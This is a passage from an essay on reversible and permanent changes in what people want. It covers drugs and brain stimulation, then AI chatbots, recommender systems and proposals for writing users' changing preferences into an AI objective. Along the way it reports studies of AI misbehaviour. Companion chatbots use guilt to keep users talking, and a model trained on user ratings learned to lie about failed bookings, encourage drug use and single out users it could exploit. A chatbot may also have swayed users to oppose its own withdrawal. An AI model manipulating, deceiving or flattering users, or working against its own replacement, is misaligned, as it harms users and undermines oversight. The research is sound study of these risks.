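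Devan Stahl and colleagues cite evidence of lasting effects to argue that the law should restrict stimulation for psychiatric illness as strictly as surgery that destroys brain tissue. Pugh replies that they have shown only that stimulation is not wholly reversible. Minor surgery and amputation both have permanent effects, but a small scar matters far less than a missing leg. Similarly, a little scarring in the brain may matter less than being able to turn off a current that makes the patient manic. This is a good answer for the effects doctors already know about, but Pugh accepts that there is little evidence about what decades of stimulation might do.

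### When a way back is not enough

Even if all the direct effects of Walter's drug would vanish on the day he stopped taking it, he wouldn't stop, because he likes what it has done to him. Stopping also wouldn't clear his debts. The ability to reverse a change protects people who regret it, so it is least useful when a treatment has also altered the patient's judgement, which is when a doctor would most want a safeguard.

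People's behaviour also doesn't reliably show whether they welcome a change. Someone who keeps taking a drug may be happy with it or may fear withdrawal. About half of patients stop GLP-1 drugs within a year, but Harvard Health's *Weaning off a GLP-1?* lists side effects, cost and access among the main reasons, so perhaps few of them wanted their old appetite back.

Someone other than the patient can also undo a treatment's effects. If an insurer stops paying for tirzepatide, a woman may get back the constant hunger she was glad to lose. That change is imposed because she didn't consent to it, even though it returns her to the desires she started with. (Some chatbot users have felt a similar loss when a company withdrew a model.) Hunter Gibble, Cao and colleagues' *Tirzepatide Associated With Improved Health-Related Quality of Life in Adults With Obesity* found that people's quality of life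 got worse after researchers switched them from tirzepatide to placebo, and that those who regained more weight fared worse. Unlike the woman who lost her coverage, these volunteers had agreed that this might happen.

### Changes that people want to keep

John, who has been sober for eleven years, has no use for a way to return to drinking vodka. Many people enter addiction treatment hoping to lose the craving for good, and a treatment that achieved this would be better for them than one they had to renew every month. Pugh similarly argues that if a single brain operation and a stimulator worked equally well, the operation would have one clear advantage, because the patient would not have to live with a device that needs maintenance and carries its own risks.

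So reversibility can't be a requirement for every acceptable change in desire. But when a change is permanent, the patient has only one chance to get the decision right, so doctors need to be surer that she has the capacity to consent, that nobody has pushed her into it and that she has wanted the change for some time. It also helps if a change becomes permanent slowly. The patients whose improvement outlasted their stimulators had years to notice a problem and turn the current off, whereas a patient whose brain tissue is surgically destroyed has no such period.

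### A trial period with a planned stop

Reversibility is most useful before anyone knows whether a change is a good one. If the treatment turns out to be a mistake, the patient can stop before it does much more harm. She can also compare life with the treatment and life without it, which she couldn't do by imagining either one. Doctors could plan for this comparison from the start. For a woman who wants semaglutide to quiet her constant thoughts about food, a trial period might go like this:

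1. Before the first dose, she writes down what she hopes to stop wanting and what she hopes to go on wanting, such as Sunday lunch with her sister. She also names someone who can tell the doctor about changes she might miss.
2. She and her doctor choose a review date, perhaps eight months away. In STEP 1, patients took 16 weeks to build up to the full dose, so this leaves her about four months on it.
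3. At the review, while she is still taking the drug, she answers the same questions and says whether she wants to continue.
4. She stops for eight weeks. The drug needs about five of them to leave her body, so she has about three weeks almost without it before she answers again.
5. She decides whether to restart, and they agree on a date for the next review.

Over those eight weeks off the drug, she would regain about 16% of the weight she had lost, according to Budini and colleagues' curve, or about 2.4 kg if she had lost 15 kg. She might also have to build up the dose again from the beginning. If that seems too much, she could try a lower dose. The American College of Cardiology's *SURMOUNT-MAINTAIN* (2026) reports that, in a trial of 441 adults, patients maintained their weight loss on either the highest dose of tirzepatide they could tolerate or a reduced dose of 5 mg. On a lower dose,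 she would find out whether she gets back something she misses, but not what she thinks when the drug is no longer affecting her.

| On the drug | After the stop | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Glad of the change | Wants to restart | She probably endorses the change, unless she only wants relief from the effects of stopping |
| Glad of the change | Prefers to stay off | The drug may have affected her approval, or she may feel that it has done its job |
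| No complaints | Notices that she had lost something | She may want a lower dose or a different treatment |
| Glad of the change | Refuses to stop | There is no comparison, and her doctor has to rely on other evidence |

The first row is the easiest to misread, because wanting a drug back doesn't by itself show whether a patient endorses the treatment or is dependent on it. Someone in heroin withdrawal also wants to restart. Semaglutide isn't addictive in that way, but it raises a similar problem. Losing weight normally makes people hungrier, and Presskreischer and colleagues explain that GLP-1 drugs weaken this response. A patient who stops may therefore be hungrier than she was before she took the drug. Her doctor should ask whether she wants to restart because of how she feels this week or how she used to live, and compare her answer with what she wrote at the beginning.

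The third row resembles the case of the 64-year-old woman whose surgery interrupted her tirzepatide for four weeks. That is between five and six half-lives, so about 98% of the drug had gone by the time she restarted on a lower dose. Nadolsky and colleagues quote her as saying she was "looking forward to exercising again". With a planned review, she might have found this out much earlier, and her doctor would have had a record of how she felt about exercise before treatment.

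A planned stop would be reckless for someone stable on methadone, because many people relapse or die after leaving treatment. That patient's review could cover the dose and the clinic's rules without stopping the medicine. Parkinson's patients can't safely stop their drugs overnight either. But before his first tablet, Walter and his doctor could have agreed to lower the dose gradually after six months and to look through his bank statements with his wife. He would still have been free to refuse when the time came. If he did, his doctor could have shown him the agreement and asked what had changed his mind.

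## How AI systems change what users want

Walter's doctor knew which drug he was taking and at what dose, and could look up its effects on other patients. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening has much less information. Usually nobody recorded what that person wanted before they started, and the company can change the chatbot at any time. Researchers have begun to study changes in what users want, but they often measure how much people use AI systems or what they believe about them instead.

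### Desires, beliefs and habits

Suppose Nadia starts using a chatbot to write emails, and a year later she talks to it most nights. Any of these changes could explain why she uses it more.

| What changed | Example | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| A belief | She thinks the chatbot gets lonely without her | Correct the belief and see whether she still wants to talk |
| A habit | She opens the app at ten every night without deciding to | Move the app to another screen and see whether she goes looking for it |
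| A desire | She would rather talk to the chatbot than ring her sister | Ask what she looks forward to, and compare her answer with one from a year ago |

A change in what a user believes can also change what they want. If Nadia wants to talk to the chatbot only because she thinks it is lonely, she may lose interest when she learns that it isn't.

People can also stay in a conversation longer without any of these changes. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had a language model chat with the chatbots on five popular companion apps and then say goodbye. In 37% of cases, the chatbot's reply used guilt, curiosity or some other pressure to prolong the conversation. A sixth app, designed for mental wellness, never did this.

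The researchers then tried such replies on 1,161 adults. When the chatbot answered a goodbye by saying it wanted to tell them one more thing, people stayed for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds after a polite farewell. Curiosity helped explain the extra time, but enjoyment didn't. In a sample of people who kept typing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they were leaving. A company that measured only minutes of use would have counted all of this time as success.

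### A trial that set friendliness like a dose

The best evidence that chatbots can change desires comes from the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, who adjusted a chatbot's friendliness by degrees. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another such list, called a "steering vector", using thousands of paired replies, one written to build a relationship with the user and the other to avoid it. Adding the vector to the model's internal numbers made the model friendlier, and subtracting it made the model more distant.

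The researchers could scale the vector to any strength between −1 and +1, and they used five settings. At the friendly end, the replies from the model (Llama 3.1 70B) included jokes, descriptions of feelings and claims of personal experience. Written instructions can produce similar behaviour, but users can get a model to stop following them. In tests with simulated requests to change style, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model barely changed.

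In the main study, 2,028 adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the second study, another 1,506 had a single session and answered questions again a month later. Within each study, the researchers randomly assigned people to a friendliness setting, to a topic (personal problems or British politics), and to a chatbot that did or did not remember earlier conversations. They did not randomly assign people to one study or the other, so comparing a month of use with a single session gives weaker evidence.

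After each conversation, people rated how engaging the chatbot was on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings fell slightly for the relationship-seeking versions and rose for the relationship-avoiding ones.

Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each Friday, people rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. These ratings were about 6 points higher with relationship-seeking chatbots. They rose by about 2 points a week across all groups, and slightly faster with the friendlier settings. People who had spent the month with a relationship-seeking chatbot also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect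 a month later.

The researchers also looked for a sign of attachment in participants' behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers were about to shut down and offered them a last conversation, which took time and earned no extra money. Of those who had used the chatbot for a month, 44% chose to say goodbye, about twice the odds for those who had used it for a single session. But similar numbers of people overall said goodbye to the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, so some may just have been polite.

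To see how individuals had changed, the researchers fitted a trend to each person's liking and another to their wanting.

| Trend over four weeks | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liked it more, wanted it more | 45.2% |
| Liked it less, wanted it more | 23.0% |
| Liked it less, wanted it less | 18.1% |
| Liked it more, wanted it less | 13.8% |

The 23.0% resemble, in a much milder form, people whose addiction has separated wanting from liking. But that figure covers everyone in the month-long study, including people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding chatbot. There was one extra case for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, which implies rates of roughly 25% and 21%. Most of the cases among people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot would therefore probably have occurred with a relationship-avoiding one too.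 Discussing personal problems with a relationship-seeking chatbot, rather than politics with a relationship-avoiding one, had a larger effect, with one extra case for every 11 people, or roughly 27% against 18%.

Relationship-seeking chatbots slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but over a month they had no measurable effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection. People who discussed personal problems ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

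Attachment and engagement peaked at a setting of 0.5, below the maximum, and people found the friendliest version less appealing. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the typical 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.28. Ordinary chatbots may therefore already be fairly close to the setting with the strongest effect.

The trial also changed beliefs. People who had used relationship-seeking chatbots were more likely to see theirs as a friend, and they rated the idea that AI systems really are conscious about 5 points higher out of 100. It is unclear how much of the extra wanting came from these beliefs.

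Four weeks is too short to know whether the attachment would have levelled off or become a problem. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and nobody checked whether they still missed it a month later. The researchers also paid people to attend, so attendance didn't show how much they wanted to come back.

The trial measured wanting by self-report, with a single question about sadness, and people can be sad on the last day of a holiday without craving another one. The 23.0% also includes people whose liking and wanting moved only slightly in opposite directions. The main measures did not cover whether people approved of wanting the chatbot more, so the trial is evidence about first-order desires, not endorsement.

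### Companions over a year

Longer studies have mostly followed people who chose to use chatbots, so it is hard to separate a chatbot's effects from people's reasons for using it. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it most intensively at the start later turned to it more for companionship and told it more about themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they had done so before.

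People who were heavily engaged at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing. The links were weak, and the researchers measured all three at the same time, so heavy engagement may not have caused the other two. Someone who has lost touch with friends, for example, may turn to a chatbot out of loneliness. A quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using Character.AI, so many people are able to stop.

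A chatbot's role can change without the user planning it. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) followed up with 114 adults a year after a five-week trial in which people who used a chatbot daily had grown more attached to it but reported no more dependence. The follow-up measured problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their life. People who had been more motivated to use AI scored higher, mainly if they now used it to manage their feelings. This was true even of those whose original motive was practical, like Nadia's. But the researchers measured problematic use only once, so they could not tell whether it had grown.

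Young adults often use "dependence" to mean something other than what existing scales measure. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026), 74 of 290 regular users said they felt dependent on AI chatbots, but existing scales did not score them as dependent. Participants associated dependence with constant use, saving effort and handing tasks over, and worried that their own abilities were fading. This kind of dependence may change users' habits and skills without changing what they want. For example, a student may want to write her own essays as much as ever but find that she no longer can.

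Some evidence is more favourable to companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites experiments in which companions temporarily relieved loneliness, sometimes about as well as talking to a human stranger, and a six-week study in which students' wellbeing improved with a companion designed for wellness. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent 21 days either talking to a companion or playing word games. Four weeks later, 14 people reported that they had kept using the chatbot after the study, while 40 had kept playing the word games. Companions don't seem to be habit-forming for everyone who tries them, though they may affect some users strongly.

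### Help that people later regret

An assistant can also lead people to act against desires they still have. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, without reading them individually. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

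In about 50 cases, users regretted sending a partner, relative or former partner a message that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. One said "it wasn't me", and another wished they had listened to their own intuition. Their desires probably hadn't changed. They may have wanted to make peace after an argument, for example, and mistakenly sent a message that didn't express that. But someone who relies on such scripts for years might eventually stop knowing what they would have said themselves.

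In separate data on rated conversations, users gave more thumbs-up than average to those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind. They rated conversations far below average when they showed signs of having already acted against their values, probably because many of them expressed regret. But they still gave above-average ratings when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know they had been misled.

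The researchers could see regret only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. A woman who left her husband on an assistant's advice and regretted it a year later would count as a satisfied user. The researchers found no confirmed case in which Claude had distorted someone's value judgements, but their method was poorly suited to finding one, because such changes could take months and the person might never notice.

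### Recommendations that people say they don't want

Recommender systems choose the posts, videos and products that people see online. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that researchers justify these systems by their ability to satisfy users' preferences, but have no coherent account of which preferences matter for users' welfare. A click shows at most that someone wanted to look, and people can want things they wish they didn't, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants his drug.

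Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared clicks with stated wishes in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They had about 800 Twitter users judge posts that the site's algorithm had chosen for them, as well as the newest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm chose more political posts that were angry or hostile to the other side. Users did not prefer the political posts it chose, though they slightly preferred its choices overall. So an algorithm can serve a desire that people would rather not act on, but it may not have created that desire, since people found quarrels hard to ignore long before Twitter.

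The evidence about habits is stronger. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid people to use social media less, and their use stayed lower after the payments stopped. Many also chose to limit their own future use when they had a tool to do it. The economists estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. Their experiment covered whole apps, so it can't separate the effect of recommendations from that of messages from friends.

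Recommendations can also change how much people say they like something. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed students a made-up prediction of how much they would enjoy a television programme. Those who saw a high prediction rated the programme higher than those who saw a low one. The effect on a single rating was small, and nobody knows whether years of recommendations cause a lasting change in taste.

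### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 15 months. OpenAI removed it on 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 launched, and restored it after users objected. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after announcing the decision on 29 January. For people who had grown attached to GPT-4o, this was a sudden stop that they hadn't chosen.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts. Users circulated petitions, organised campaigns and discussed ways to keep access through other OpenAI services. About 40% of the posts with enough content to analyse gave a reason for keeping the model or objecting to the changes. Of these, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% the way it talked, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement.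 (Some posts gave two reasons.)

Some users described losing GPT-4o as a bereavement. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) takes its title from one user's plea, and quotes another who had named their companion Rui: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) had cried all morning. Other users in that paper made the more practical complaint that the new model reasoned badly and contradicted itself.

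Like the willing addict, many of these users wanted the model, approved of wanting it and worked to get it back. Their approval is evidence that they valued it, and some said the model had helped them with depression or anxiety. But their approval has the same weakness as Walter's approval of poker. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can influence its users to oppose its withdrawal. If this model did so, it partly caused their protests.

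The posts can't show whether GPT-4o changed what its users wanted. People who were indifferent to losing it, or relieved, had little reason to use the hashtag, and nobody had asked the campaigners what they wanted before they started using GPT-4o. A lonely user may already have wanted company, in which case the model would have satisfied that desire and added a new one for a particular companion.

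That attachment may also be easier to transfer than it feels. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, they saw the chatbot much as they saw their own companion. But none of them had to give up that companion, so they were not grieving for it. To learn more from the next withdrawal, a company could ask users beforehand what they expect to miss, then ask them again two months later.

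### How training can reward changing the user

Companies often train chatbots partly on people's ratings, which makes highly rated replies more likely regardless of why people liked them. A user might give a thumbs-up because a reply solved her problem, or because it flattered her or hid a mistake.

Suppose that certain replies make her want late-night conversation slightly more. She then comes back more often and approves of more replies. If the company trains on her return visits, or on her total approval over a month, it will reward the replies that changed her, even if nobody meant to change anyone. Training on each reply's rating separately would mostly not reward this delayed effect, though it could still reward flattery.

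Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested part of this route directly. They took a small model that had already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of their conversations with it. The model learned to claim that bookings had succeeded when they had failed. It also learned to encourage users who were tempted by drugs or violence and rewarded encouragement. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks, and many more of these users went ahead.

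The model could also learn which users to manipulate. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to recognise them from clues in their background and behaved well with almost everyone else. A company that tested it on typical users would probably have missed the problem. Safety training did little to help, and using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

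This is good evidence that training on approval can produce manipulation, but weaker evidence that it changes desires. The researchers used other language models to simulate the users, and they accept that their set-up for undecided users was unrealistic. The simulated users tempted by drugs already had the desire the chatbot encouraged. No one has yet trained a chatbot on real people's approval and then measured whether those people's desires changed.

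Companies have done something close to parts of this experiment. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes how the companion app Chai trained a second model to predict which replies would keep people talking, and used it to choose among possible replies. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and over 30% more users came back. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users excessively. OpenAI later said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which may have weakened its checks on flattery.

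Training on human preferences doesn't always have this effect. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test conversations that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement, and generated 32 replies to each. They then used a standard preference model to select the replies that scored highest for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This selection didn't increase how often Claude took over, and barely reduced it.

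Companies could also wait before asking for ratings. In the British trial, the friendly chatbots had lost most of their advantage by the twentieth session, so ratings collected after a month would have rewarded friendliness much less than ratings collected on the first day. They would still have favored the friendly versions, which people found 4 points more engaging even then.

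## Writing the criteria into an AI system's objective

A company that waits a month before asking users to rate its chatbot, then trains on those ratings, is choosing users' later preferences over the ones they had when they signed up. Those preferences may have changed, possibly because of the chatbot. Some researchers have tried to make the choice between earlier and later preferences explicit by writing it into the objective, the score an AI system is trained to maximise.

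### A user whose preferences can move

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action and receives a reward, and the world changes to a new state that depends partly on that action. The system learns to collect as much total reward as it can. In the standard version, the rule for giving rewards never changes.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let the reward function change along with the user. Their "dynamic reward" model includes both the state of the world and the user's state of mind, *θ* (theta), and the AI's actions can alter either one. In a simple case, *R*(*a*, *θ*) is the score that a user in state of mind *θ* gives to action *a*. The same action can score differently next month than it does today, and the AI's earlier actions may have caused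 the difference.

*θ* includes beliefs and moods as well as desires, because the usual methods of learning what people want from their clicks and ratings can't reliably separate the three. If Nadia talks to her chatbot at night because she thinks it gets lonely, the model may give her the same scores as someone who simply likes the company. The model doesn't specify which state of mind's scores to use, so the designer has to decide.

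### How pleasing Bob turns him into a conspiracy theorist

In the main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. The content makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. If the AI does nothing, he goes back to his original outlook. Bob's scores depend on his current outlook.

| | AI shows conspiracy content | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | +10 |
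| Altered Bob | +100 | −100 |

Suppose the designer wants the AI to satisfy Bob in the moment, so each action gets the score Bob gives it when it happens. The AI then maximises *R*(*a*₁, *θ*₁) + *R*(*a*₂, *θ*₂) and so on, where *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are Bob's states of mind at the first and second steps. The first nudge scores −100 because the original Bob hates it, but each later nudge scores 100 because he has changed by then.

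| Number of steps | Conspiracy content every time | Nothing every time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 200 = 100 | 30 |
| 10 | −100 + 900 = 800 | 100 |

The AI does better by leaving Bob alone over two steps but by converting him over three or more, and the advantage of converting him grows with the number of steps. Nobody asked the AI to change Bob, but doing so pays off because the altered Bob gives higher scores. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over a long period have much the same objective, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

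The result depends on the scores each version of Bob gives. If the original Bob would be horrified to become a conspiracy theorist, he would have reason to give the first nudge a much lower score. To protect himself, he would have to score it below −800 over ten steps, or below −8,900 over a hundred. But the altered Bob could then raise his own scores to reverse the result, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding the scores also assumes that a point of the original Bob's horror is worth the same as a point of the altered Bob's pleasure, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that.

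A company could instead train its system to look only one step ahead. That protects the original Bob, because the system is no longer rewarded for the first nudge, but a Bob who was already a conspiracy theorist would keep getting the content. Some bad influence is also rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less next month, and a system that looks one step ahead ignores the loss of trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

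### Whose preferences should count

The designer can choose a different judge. Over ten steps, the choice changes what the AI does to Bob.

| Preferences that do the scoring | Ten nudges | Ten steps of nothing | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those he starts with | −1,000 | 100 | Leaves him alone |
| Those he has at each step | 800 | 100 | Converts him |
| Those he ends with | 1,000 | 100 | Converts him |
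| All those he could come to have | −1,000 (original Bob); 1,000 (altered Bob) | 100 (original Bob); −1,000 (altered Bob) | Leaves him alone |

People often understand an experience better once it is over, which is a respectable argument for relying on the preferences Bob ends with. Stone's "thank you" theory appealed to a similar idea. But using those preferences gives the AI even more reason to convert Bob, because the altered Bob now scores the first nudge as well. Converting him scores higher within a single step, by 100 points to 10. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, because raters score a reply only after it has affected them.

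Relying on Bob's initial preferences protects him only if those preferences were good. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy content and will draw him back if he starts to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking him about his preferences again every few months might not help, because he would keep asking for more. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly criticizes systems closely fitted to a user's past preferences, because these systems will suit the user less and less as circumstances change. For example, an assistant that learned John's preferences on the day he left rehab would have kept helping him buy vodka.

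Using the original person as the judge doesn't always stop an AI from changing people either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he lives as a poet he hates it, and his own score for each step falls to −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved.

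Carroll and colleagues also consider compromises. The AI could score its actions by the preferences Bob would have developed without it, or it could be forbidden to alter how his preferences develop. Both rules prevent an AI from helping people change for the better, and the first would still push Derek into poetry. The designer could instead pick one set of preferences as the correct one. That works if the designer picks well, but it puts the designer in the position of the psychiatrists who decided which of their patients' values were "pathological".

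The last row of the table comes from a rule that Carroll and colleagues propose themselves. The AI may follow a plan only if every version of the user it could bring about would rate the plan at least as highly as doing nothing. If several plans pass, the AI chooses one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. A tutor could pass this test if the student would welcome the lessons both before and after taking them. Bob's AI can't nudge him under this rule, because the original Bob would veto every nudge by rating it below doing nothing. The altered Bob would score ten steps of doing nothing at −1,000, but he can't force the AI to act, because the rule lets each version veto only action.

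An AI made safe in this way often does nothing. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. While she is tired she doesn't want the nudge, but once she has some energy she is glad of it and would want the AI to nudge her the next time she is tired. Her scores are exactly the same as Bob's, so an objective that uses only these scores will have the AI either nudge Diana and convert Bob to conspiracy theories, or do neither.

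No formula that uses only these scores can treat Bob and Diana differently. John's case could have the same scores too, since he dreaded sober life before he tried it and was glad of it afterwards. To tell the cases apart, a designer would need information beyond the scores, most obviously whether Diana asked for the nudges when she installed the app. A doctor would ask the same question about consent.

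### Endorsement as a constraint

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose an AI that would maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only by means that respect five limits on how it may change that person. They call these limits meta-preferences, the AI literature's term for preferences about how one's preferences may change. They don't look for a single correct judge.

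One limit is "reflective endorsement". At the end of some period, the person looks back over everything that happened and judges it by the preferences they have then. The AI meets the limit if the person's dissatisfaction is below a set tolerance.

The AI easily passes the test with the altered Bob, who looks back on ten nudges, gives each of them 100 points and regrets nothing. The test can even reward the AI for never stopping. If it shows Bob conspiracy content once and then stops, it may fail, because he returns to his original outlook and is appalled, whereas it passes if it keeps going. The formula has the same problem as relying on Walter's approval of poker.

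Kanwal and Tran mention that the AI could be required to have the person's endorsement over a period instead of on one date. That would help if the period included a time when the person was free of the AI's influence. But someone would still have to choose the dates, and psychiatric patients' verdicts on their treatment varied with the date.

Another of the five limits, "epistemic integrity", might apply to Bob's case. It forbids an AI from increasing the factual errors on which a person's preferences depend, and conspiracy theories usually contain many such errors. It would help Walter less, since he may know the odds at poker well. It would also help Nadia less if she comes to prefer her chatbot to her sister without believing anything false about either.

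The "inner coherence" limit restricts conflict between a person's momentary wants, goals, commitments and values. It would protect someone whose new urge clashes with what they care about, as the unwilling addict's does. But a drug that gave Walter an urge to gamble and also softened his opinion of gambling would be more likely to satisfy the limit than one that gave him only the urge, because it would cause less conflict even though it changed him more.

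The fifth limit, "empowerment under uncertainty", applies when the AI is unsure what the person really wants. The AI should then keep the person's options open, including the option of coming to want something else. Of the five limits, this is the closest to reversibility, though Kanwal and Tran give no formula for it.

None of the five criteria requires the person to agree beforehand, so someone could satisfy all of them without ever learning that the AI might change what they want.

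### A budget for influence

The remaining limit, "bounded influence", is stricter. It restricts how far the person's preferences can differ from those they would have had under a baseline, such as having no AI system. The difference at each step must stay below a maximum, and the sum of the differences must stay within a separate limit.

Suppose a man rates his desire for alcohol at 8 out of 10, and it would stay there without help. A coaching app lowers it by one point a week until it reaches 2, where it stays. Each week, the gap between his rating and the baseline of 8 counts against a total budget of 100. The gap is 1 in the first week, 2 in the second and 6 from the sixth week onwards. The app has used 21 points by the end of week six and goes over budget in week 20, although the man's desire hasn't changed for more than three months. The app uses more of the budget every week that he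 stays recovered, and would stop only if his desire returned to 8.

As written, the limit per step restricts how far the man may be from the baseline at any moment, however slowly he got there, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed. If the maximum gap were 5, the app would break the rule in week six even if the man had taken years to get that far. A limit on speed would have to compare the gap in one week with the gap in the week before.

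They accept that comparison with no intervention is inadequate for problems such as addiction, where leaving someone alone may do more harm than changing them. They also suggest that the baseline could vary. For example, a designer might compare an AI tutor with a human one. Similarly, the designer of the coaching app could use a good addiction counsellor as the baseline, and the app would pass if it changed the man about as much as the counsellor would have. But a designer who chooses that baseline has already decided that wanting less alcohol is an improvement.

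The man could make that decision himself. He might give the app a large budget for influencing his desire to drink and almost none for influencing his interest in friends or food. The objective would then include his consent and treat an unexpected change differently from the one he asked for. He would still need to know enough to set the budgets sensibly, and few people could say how many points of influence they want.

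The formula also compares averages, so opposite changes can cancel out. If a companion app made half its users want it much more and the other half want it much less, a company that averaged across all of them might find no gap.

### A recommender inside a trusted range

Researchers have tested a rule of this general kind, though only on simulated people. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) introduced the "trust region", a range of behaviour that designers believe is safe. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues published a fuller version in 2022, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

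They first trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, to predict how an unreleased recommender would change users' preferences. Then they chose two sets of preferences as benchmarks. These were what each user wanted at the start and what the user would have come to want if the recommender had picked items at random, which they called the "natural" shift. Finally, they trained a recommender to choose items that would score well by both benchmarks and by the user's preferences at the time.

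An ordinary recommender trained for long-term engagement drove most users towards the same preferences, which made them more predictable and easier to engage. It scored 7.49 for engagement, but its choices scored slightly below zero when judged by either the users' starting preferences or their "natural" ones. The restricted recommender scored 5.28 for engagement, about 30% less, but 6.21 by the starting preferences and 4.57 by the natural ones. The three scores added up to 6.33 for the ordinary recommender and 16.05 for the restricted one.

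That rise is less impressive than it looks, because the restricted recommender was trained on exactly that total. It shows that training can keep a system close to a benchmark once someone supplies one. The benchmarks are debatable, since a random feed also influences people, and a system that kept everyone close to their initial preferences would interfere with ordinary growing up.

These results also assumed perfect knowledge of how the simulated users change. When the researchers trained the recommenders on a learned model of the users instead, the restricted recommender still did far better. But the unrestricted one's estimated score under that model was 7.17, while its true score was 3.36. The estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but badly understated how far the unrestricted one had shifted the users' preferences. The researchers had also designed the simulation so that manipulation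 would be rewarded, and they note that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways.

### Judging how the change came about

All these rules compare what people want at different times. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that such comparisons leave out people's opinions about changing. Someone may have what Frankfurt called a second-order desire, such as wanting to be rid of a racist instinct. People also care about how they change. A man might be happy to lose that instinct by making new friends but object to losing it through subliminal messages.

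Franklin and colleagues call the first kind of opinion a meta-preference and the second a "preference-change preference". Preference-change preferences could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. If the AI asked them both, Bob might say that he never wants it to draw him into conspiracy theories, and Diana might say that it should nudge her even when she grumbles. The AI would have to ask before the change, as in a self-binding directive, because Bob might answer differently afterwards. Carroll and colleagues similarly suggest letting people score the move from one state of mind to another, which their present model can't represent directly.

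Franklin and colleagues draw on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that an influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. This definition fits subliminal messages well, but it also covers semaglutide, which patients can consent to taking. An AI system would therefore need information about both the method and whether the person had agreed to it. Franklin and colleagues also warn against always giving priority to the higher preference. A smoker who loves smoking and has only a faint wish to quit hasn't clearly asked anyone to intervene.

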